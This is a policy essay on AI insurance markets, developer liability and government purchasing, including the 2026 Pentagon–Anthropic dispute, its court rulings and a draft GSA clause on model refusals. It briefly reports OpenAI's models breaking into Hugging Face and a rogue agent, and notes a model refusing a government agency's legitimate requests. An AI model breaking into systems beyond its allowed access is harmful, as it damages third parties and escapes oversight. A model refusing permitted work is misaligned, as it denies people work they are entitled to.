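Insurers can push businesses to follow a technical standard by charging more to those that ignore it, or by refusing to cover them. Fire insurers did this with American building codes. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), underwriters founded the association behind the fire codes in 1896, and insurers still base prices partly on how strictly each town enforces them. Some people hope insurers will discipline AI companies in the same way, but in 2026 many American insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their policies.

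### How insurance changes behaviour

An insurer can require precautions, charge less to customers who take them, send inspectors, and turn away customers who look too risky. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that insurers reject claims from customers who broke the terms, pay for safety research, and lobby for stricter laws. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

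Suppose a clinic's AI assistant has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a yearly test costing $60,000 would halve that chance. The test lowers the expected loss by $100,000 a year, so a clinic that pays its own losses will run it. A clinic with full insurance at a fixed price gains nothing from the test and may drop it, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer can check whether the clinic ran the test, it can restore the incentive by taking $100,000 off the premium of a clinic that did.

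That only restores the incentive the clinic had without insurance. Insurance makes a business safer than it would be uninsured when something else has already weakened its incentive to prevent harm. If the clinic owned only $3 million, bankruptcy would limit its loss to $3 million, and the test would be worth just $30,000 a year to it. Lawyers call such a business judgment-proof. An insurer that owes the full $10 million has reason to insist on the test. Trout argues that insurers can also counteract races between competitors and overconfidence about rare disasters.

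All this depends on loss data, because an insurer can't price the test without knowing how much it lowers the risk. Losses must also have a known ceiling and not all happen at once, or one bad year could bankrupt the insurer. Finally, the customer has to need the cover. Tanker owners do, because nearly all major oil terminals turn away uninsured ships. In 2012 the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by denying them insurance.

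Insurers have poor data on generative AI's risks and no clear ceiling on its losses. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability and found that it violated three and strained five. CSIS lists the three violated criteria twice, and the lists differ. Both include the largest possible loss and insurers' ignorance of what customers do with AI, but the third item is average loss in one list and loss frequency in the other. The losses also differ in kind, which adds to insurers' difficulty. CSIS's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars, over a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

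### Exclusions and AI-only policies

The Insurance Services Office writes policy wording that many American insurers use. Its optional exclusion for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. The exclusion applies to commercial general liability, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to CSIS. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests.

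The exclusions differ in wording. W.R. Berkley's bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's lawyer could remove a company's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. AIG obtained approval to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so. The approvals show what insurers may do at the next renewal, not how many customers have already lost cover.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions had also moved beyond general liability and were spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

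An exclusion gives a business no guidance on using AI safely. It might still make the clinic more careful, but only if the clinic noticed that it would again have to pay for its own losses. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, thinks many companies have lost cover without knowing it (interviewed in Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

Many older policies don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and a customer may not learn whether a policy covers an AI-related loss until a court decides. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies, where nobody has priced it. The paper's co-authors include staff of AIUC, large insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market,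 thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold performance guarantees for particular AI systems, which pay out when a system falls below an agreed accuracy. AIUC comes closest to governing its customers, because it makes cover conditional on a safety certificate for their AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. AXA XL covers companies that build or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, so its cover excludes most small businesses.

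### What insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats, such as false answers, deepfake fraud and poisoned training data, with 26 insurance products and policy wordings as of May 2026. Fourteen were AI products or extensions, six were ordinary kinds of policy, and six were exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people separately coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material and settled disagreements by discussion.

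| Insurers' public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | |

The table probably makes cover look more common than it is. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they call the result an upper bound. They also gave every product the same weight, regardless of how many customers it has. Four products, from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, account for 137 of the 243 combinations with cover. The Insurance Services Office's exclusion accounts for only three of the 91 exclusions, although any American insurer that uses the office's forms can adopt it.

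Insurance cover doesn't closely match what goes wrong in practice. A companion study of 3,054 public incidents found none caused by model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), yet seven products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

The study's most important result for frontier developers is that no product covers the losses that accumulate across policyholders when a fault in one model harms thousands of businesses at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss, expects about $100 million in annual claims. If all of them depend on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers.

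### Who pays when a model fails

Suppose a clinic pays a software vendor $300,000 a year for an AI assistant, and the vendor pays OpenAI $2 million a year for the model behind it. Bad advice from the model costs the clinic $10 million. If the clinic's liability policy excludes AI, the clinic turns to the vendor, whose contract limits claims to one year's fees, or $300,000. The vendor then asks OpenAI to repay that sum. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, here $2 million, but the vendor owes the clinic only $300,000, so OpenAI pays at most that amount, or 3% of the loss.

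An AI policy would protect the clinic but wouldn't change what OpenAI pays, because an insurer can generally recover only what its customer could have claimed. When a fault is widespread, the developer pays an even smaller share of the losses. If the same advice harmed 100 of the vendor's clinics, they could claim $30 million from the vendor, which could still recover only $2 million from OpenAI. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to compensate customers who face infringement claims.

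These limits don't bind people outside the contracts. A patient could sue the developer directly, as the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have done. Hugging Face, which also had no contract with OpenAI, asked it after the attack for $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. A company's insurance might not cover what a rogue agent does if the policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor.

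Insurers could still influence developers indirectly by charging less to businesses that choose a safer model, but they would first have to know which models are safer. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers can't properly evaluate frontier models because benchmarks no longer distinguish between them and developers restrict access to the most dangerous models.

### How frontier developers insure themselves

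In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion that year, so even $300 million was only about eight days' worth. It is also less than a third of the property damage threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which is $1 billion. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues consider a disaster that causes $100 billion in direct damage, and $300 million would cover 0.3% of that.

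Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 also warns investors that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

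Anthropic has little need for the insurance it could buy. It earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Trout estimated in 2025 that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and thought a sudden loss of that size could bankrupt several AI startups. Anthropic could now pay that amount in cash, although it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. No insurer will cover losses large enough to ruin the company.

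OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds itself. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some risks. A captive sets money aside, but no outsider assesses the developer's safety. If the captive passes some of the risk to a reinsurer, the reinsurer might ask about safety.

Insurance for directors and officers may give underwriters more influence. It pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, who could otherwise lose their own savings, so a listed company struggles to recruit directors without it. An underwriter could ask how the board oversees dangerous tests before agreeing to cover its members. Sellers reports that this cover is becoming more expensive for Anthropic, but a board can't work out what to fix from a higher price alone.

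### Boilers, reactors and ransomware

Steam boilers are the most encouraging precedent. They often exploded in the nineteenth century, and in 1866 a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers examined each boiler before the company insured it and returned regularly to check for corrosion and faulty valves. Factory owners wanted the inspections as much as the payouts, because an explosion could destroy their business. Explosions later became much rarer, though better steel, state inspection laws and a 1914 engineering code also helped.

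Inspectors of AI models have much less theory to rely on than boiler inspectors, who knew what a cracked plate meant. A fault in a model can also appear everywhere the model is used at once, whereas a boiler explosion in one factory didn't set off boilers in others. Hartford's modern successor, now part of Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. Those customers are more like the old factory owners than a frontier developer is.

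Nuclear accidents can cause very large losses. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers made clear that they wouldn't cover reactors at any price utilities could pay. An operator now buys $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total pool of roughly $16 billion. If losses exceeded that pool, the federal government would have to decide how to compensate victims.

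The pool gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up their own inspection body, and their mutual insurer used that body's ratings in setting premiums. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on this history to predict that insurers of AI developers would model risks, monitor their customers and press for stricter rules. But nuclear insurers worked alongside a federal regulator that licenses every reactor and can shut it down, so nobody can tell how safe the industry would have been with insurers alone.

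Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI because it had no such regulator behind it. The market took about 20 years to mature. EconoFact explains that insurers lacked reliable records of losses and sometimes needed intrusive access to customers' systems. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed further attacks.

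Cyber insurers became stricter after their ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020. Many began to refuse applicants that didn't protect accounts with a second login step. That probably helped some companies, but it came after years of losses, and many of the same precautions won't help with AI. Kenneally told Hinton that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents.

CSIS argues that cyber insurers failed because they couldn't see inside their customers' systems and never pooled their data. The history of anaesthesia offers some support for this view. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues say a project that collected closed malpractice claims helped reduce deaths sharply by showing doctors which mistakes kept recurring.

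### Compulsory cover and a federal backstop

CSIS wants to build for AI what cyber insurers lacked. It makes four proposals:

- The standards agency NIST would collect anonymous reports of AI incidents, and a new law would require companies to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- State insurance commissioners would agree on how broad exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
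- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, but in stages, because it can't set the amounts responsibly without loss data.
- Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS paper.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated, because existing policies already cover some AI claims and a dedicated AI insurance market will grow. They may be right about chatbots that give wrong answers, but their argument is weaker for catastrophes, which cyber insurers haven't learned to insure either.

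None of the four proposals would make developers buy insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for governments to require it, as they do for nuclear power. Trout wants a mandate that covers only catastrophes and rules out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. Trout also wants the mandate to lead to a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own.

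A mandate would change prices less than its supporters might hope. The developer in the earlier examples earns $40 billion a year. If its insurer owed $20 billion in a catastrophe and put the yearly chance of one at 1%, the premium would be about $200 million before the insurer's own costs. A precaution that halved that chance would save the developer $100 million a year in premiums, enough to cover the extra tests costing $50 million but not a three-month worldwide delay costing $3.5 billion. The delay would have to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 17.5 percentage points to pay for itself.

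An insurer would have far more power through refusing cover than through setting its price, because a developer couldn't legally operate without cover. If there were only one insurer, the developer couldn't go to a competitor that asked fewer questions. But if that insurer were a mutual, developers would own the organisation that judged them, so a government would have to make sure the mutual could still refuse them cover.

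The usual objection to a federal backstop is that a developer will take less care if taxpayers pay for its disasters. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues raise this objection to the American backstop for terrorism insurance, which they say works in practice as a subsidy. CSIS therefore prefers layered coverage like that for nuclear power. In the version it discusses, about $500 million of private insurance would pay first, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and then the federal government.

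Pooling losses can also weaken each developer's incentive to prevent them. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, the one that caused it would pay $4 billion instead of the full amount. The other four would have good reason to inspect it beforehand, but AI companies guard their secrets from one another more closely than utilities do. An independent inspector, or higher contributions from careless members, could make up for some of this.

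Federal money above the pool would weaken incentives less than it seems to. A company that can pay $100 billion before going bankrupt has no financial reason to distinguish between a $200 billion loss and a $2 trillion one, with or without a backstop. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes creating such a reason by having the government charge developers a compulsory fee that rises with their risk. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, under a scoring system designed to reward honest answers. The fee would still depend on opinions about events that have never happened, and some of the people surveyed would want it to be low.

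### An estimate for insurers

The ministry could tell its insurers to state in each policy whether it covers AI, as Lloyd's began requiring for cyber risks in 2019. This would cost little, need no permission from Washington and warn hospitals and small businesses that they have no protection. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests another inexpensive step, in which a government asks insurers to estimate the losses from imagined AI disasters, as the United States already does for terrorism. Germany and Switzerland, where the largest reinsurers are based, would be good places to try this.

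| Question | Insurance for businesses that use AI | Developers' own insurance today | Compulsory catastrophe cover, if a government required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the AI trajectory would change? | Uses, and who bears losses | Who bears losses, and perhaps how boards oversee safety | Safety practice, and internal use if the policy covered it |
| Through which channel? | Conditions, prices and refusal of cover | Mostly directors' cover | Refusal of cover, backed by law |
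| At what cost to the target? | Moderate, and high for a business whose customers demand proof of insurance | Low, because the richest developers can pay most insurable losses themselves | Premiums perhaps in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and far more if the insurer refused |
| At what cost to the actor after escalation? | Lost customers, if rival insurers ask for less | Lost business to captives | Industry lobbying, and a large bill for taxpayers if the government stands behind the insurer |
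| Compared with what counterfactual? | Fear of lawsuits already makes some businesses careful | Developers would do much the same without insurance | Regulators could require the same precautions directly, if they had the expertise |

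## Public buyers and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and like an insurer they can refuse to deal with a company that won't accept their terms. In 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used this power against Anthropic. It wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use the company's models.

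### How an agency sets rules by buying

A purchasing agency can set rules without a new law by writing them into its contracts. A contract might require the company to provide a test report before each update. One official can add the same clause to many contracts at once. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

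Agencies also keep lists of approved suppliers and products. A company that wants to be on such a list has to meet the conditions before it has sold anything. A Pentagon security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before the company could support classified projects.

The harshest thing a public buyer can do is exclude a supplier. American agencies can do this for fraud or bad work, usually after giving the supplier notice and a chance to reply. Other government contractors then can't give that supplier most subcontracts above $45,000, so it loses sales to private companies as well as to the government.

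### The contract and its two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies already used Anthropic's model, Claude, and since March 2025 they had used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic let these agencies use Claude for some purposes it forbade to other customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

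Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms. When a developer trains restraints into a model, by contrast, the model itself refuses requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

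In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

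The Pentagon believed that the government, not a supplier, should choose among lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, also feared that a supplier who disapproved of an operation might interfere with it. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press articles in the court file link that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

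### From ultimatum to exclusion

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

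Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and others had dropped Claude.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, calls it the first applied to an American company. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

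The designation rested on two laws. The older one, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it also covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic had to challenge the designations under the two laws in different courts.

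### Opposite rulings in California and Washington

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public statements. Michael's four-page memorandum, the government's only written justification, said Anthropic had become riskier partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

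By then, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, because Anthropic can't access a model once the military has it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It also admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law's definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic decides how each new version of Claude will behave, and the military can't use an old version indefinitely. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

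Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at people who sabotage products by deception, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. A supplier that states its limits openly in a contract is not deceiving anyone. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

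The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges also disagreed about the government's motive, and there is evidence on both sides. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and lost its government business only after it rejected the clause. But Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and announced its punishment on social media before officials had written the risk assessment. The refusal probably caused the break with the government, and anger at the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

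The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do. It also partly supports banning Claude from contractors' products for the military, because those products could carry the same limits. It doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude in its civilian work.

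On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the court to agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the 2018 law will keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

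### A small contract and a large threat

Cancelling the contract would have done Anthropic little financial harm. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the annual revenue rate of about $14 billion that Anthropic reported in February 2026. By the third quarter, when the company's quarterly revenue was $16.8 billion, the share would have been about 0.15%.

The designation threatened much more because it affected what other companies bought. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

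| What Anthropic could lose | Amount | Share of a year's revenue at February's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contract | Up to $100 million a year | 0.7% |
| All business affected by the full ban, if "multiple billions" means at least two | At least $2 billion in 2026 | At least 14% |

The threatened loss was therefore at least twenty times the contract's yearly value. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking a court for protection, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. The estimate also assumed that Hegseth's ban on all dealings would stand. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* reports that the government later confirmed contractors wouldn't lose Pentagon work for using Claude elsewhere. The part of the designation that survived probably costs Anthropic far less than $2 billion.

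The bargaining condition used earlier, c < q × L, helps explain why Anthropic refused. If half of the lost $2 billion would have gone on running costs, L was $1 billion. If Anthropic also thought the full ban had a 50% chance of surviving in court, q was 0.5 and the expected loss from the threat was $500 million.

The cost of giving in, c, is harder to estimate in dollars. Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Researchers who had joined because of its safety policies might have left, as might some customers. A fatal mistake by a weapon running on Claude could have done more damage than the ban. A company could reasonably value c at more than $500 million, particularly if it expected another demand after the first concession.

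A threat also works only if the target believes that complying will end the danger. The government later told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded that signing on 27 February would not have saved the company. Amodei couldn't have known that in February, but her conclusion gives the next supplier a reason to doubt that a concession will protect it.

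The dispute also hurt the Pentagon, which gave itself six months to replace a model it rated highly. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the same department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

Anthropic could refuse because most of its customers had nothing to do with the military. A developer that earned 60% of its revenue from the Pentagon and its contractors would almost certainly have signed. The Pentagon didn't need Anthropic's consent if it could buy elsewhere, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that that deal's safeguards were "safety theater", although he was describing a rival. Henderson's warning suggests that the designation may have influenced other suppliers more than it influenced Anthropic, which kept both limits.

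### Purchasing rules for all federal suppliers

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause would require suppliers to let agencies use their systems for any lawful government purpose, and it would bar those systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

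Under the draft, an agency with legal authority to rank people by their political opinions could insist on using a model to do so, even if the developer's policy forbids it. If officials read "discretionary" broadly, the clause could also cover refusals that the developer had trained into the model. The developer would then need a separate government version with fewer refusals. A large company can afford this, as Claude Gov shows, so the change could be limited to government contracts.

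There is a good argument for such a clause. A government scientist who studies dangerous viruses shouldn't have to talk a model into helping, and governments, unlike software companies, can be voted out. But a model may be unreliable for some lawful uses, and its developer often knows its weaknesses best. A better clause might let suppliers keep restrictions that they can justify with test results.

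The draft would also have tightened some rules, for example by stopping suppliers from training their models on government data. GSA had planned to add the clause to its main list of pre-approved suppliers that spring, but left it out of that update after companies objected.

A White House memorandum of December 2025 on "unbiased AI" told agencies to require in their contracts that language models answer truthfully, which includes admitting uncertainty, and be ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide documents such as their usage policy and a summary of how the model works, and an agency can end the contract if a supplier doesn't comply.

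The documents could help agencies notice weaknesses. Neutrality is much harder to check, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. A supplier that fears losing its contract may train a model to avoid whatever annoys the current administration. If it did this by changing the main model's training, customers everywhere would get the changed model.

Buyers can therefore weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. They notice when a product refuses a task, whereas regulators mostly hear about the harm it does to other people. A buyer that cares about safety has to decide in advance which refusals it wants to keep.

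### What states and cities put in their contracts

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, analysed American states' AI contracts and classed 77% of their content as boilerplate, or standard wording that agencies reuse across contracts. Only 5.3% of the provisions dealt with transparency, meaning what the supplier must reveal.

Boilerplate can be useful. A standard termination clause lets a city drop a chatbot that gives residents wrong advice, and one strong testing provision can matter more than ten weak ones. But standard wording usually leaves out problems peculiar to AI. For instance, a supplier may replace the underlying model during the contract, and the tests the city ran before buying then no longer apply to the product it has.

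Government auditors reported in April 2026 that agencies lacked expertise in AI. This lack of expertise weakens even a well-written contract clause, because a supplier has little reason to worry about poor test results if nobody at the city buying its system can understand them.

A city's demand may not reach the frontier developer if the city buys through a software vendor, as the clinic in the insurance example did. The vendor can promise to keep records and let a person review decisions, but not to change how OpenAI trains its models.

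### Whether pooled buying would help

The hypothetical developer used earlier has revenue of $40 billion a year and keeps half of it after running costs. A city that spends $1 million a year on its model can threaten it with a loss of $500,000. The developer won't run extra tests costing $50 million to avoid that loss. A hundred such cities could together threaten a loss of $50 million, which is just enough if the developer is certain that all of them will leave. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will leave, the group needs two hundred cities.

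Such a group is fragile for the same reason as the treaty coalition discussed earlier. The developer can offer a few members a discount, and a city whose staff already depend on the product will be tempted to take it. A joint contract helps because the members negotiate once and none has to hold out alone. American states already buy software this way through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing cooperative.

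Cities would probably benefit more from pooling expertise than from pooling money. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, gives its members standard AI contract terms and a form on which suppliers describe how their system works and how they tested it. A town with no AI specialist can use the form immediately, and ten towns could split the salary of one specialist who understands the suppliers' answers.

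A large pool of buyers can still spread a bad rule faster. GSA's draft clause worried suppliers so much because GSA buys for many agencies. A weak transparency clause in a joint contract would likewise reach every member, and they might not review it for years.

### An estimate for a defence ministry and a city

The defence ministry entry in the table describes a buyer as large as the Pentagon. A small country's ministry would have the same channel of influence but could rarely threaten a developer's other sales.

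| Question | Large defence ministry | City |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the AI trajectory would change? | Uses, by adding or removing limits on military work, and safety practice in government versions | Uses, mainly records, notice of changes and human review |
| Through which channel? | Government purchasing, backed by exclusion from contractors' products | Government purchasing, alone or in a pool |
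| At what cost to the target? | Small if it loses one contract, possibly billions if the ban reaches other customers | Low for disclosure, far too high for changes to the model's training |
| At what cost to the actor after escalation? | Loss of a good model, years in court and more cautious suppliers | A higher price, fewer bidders or a delayed project |
| Compared with what counterfactual? | Anthropic had already dropped most restrictions, and other developers were willing to sell | Suppliers may already give the same documents to larger customers |

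A ministry with little money could write one clause for all of its government's AI contracts. The clause would require suppliers to pass on any safety report the developer already publishes under state or European law, give notice before they replace the model, and report any safeguard they switched off at a customer's request. Developers would have little reason to refuse, and the government would find out when its own agencies were asking for weaker safeguards.
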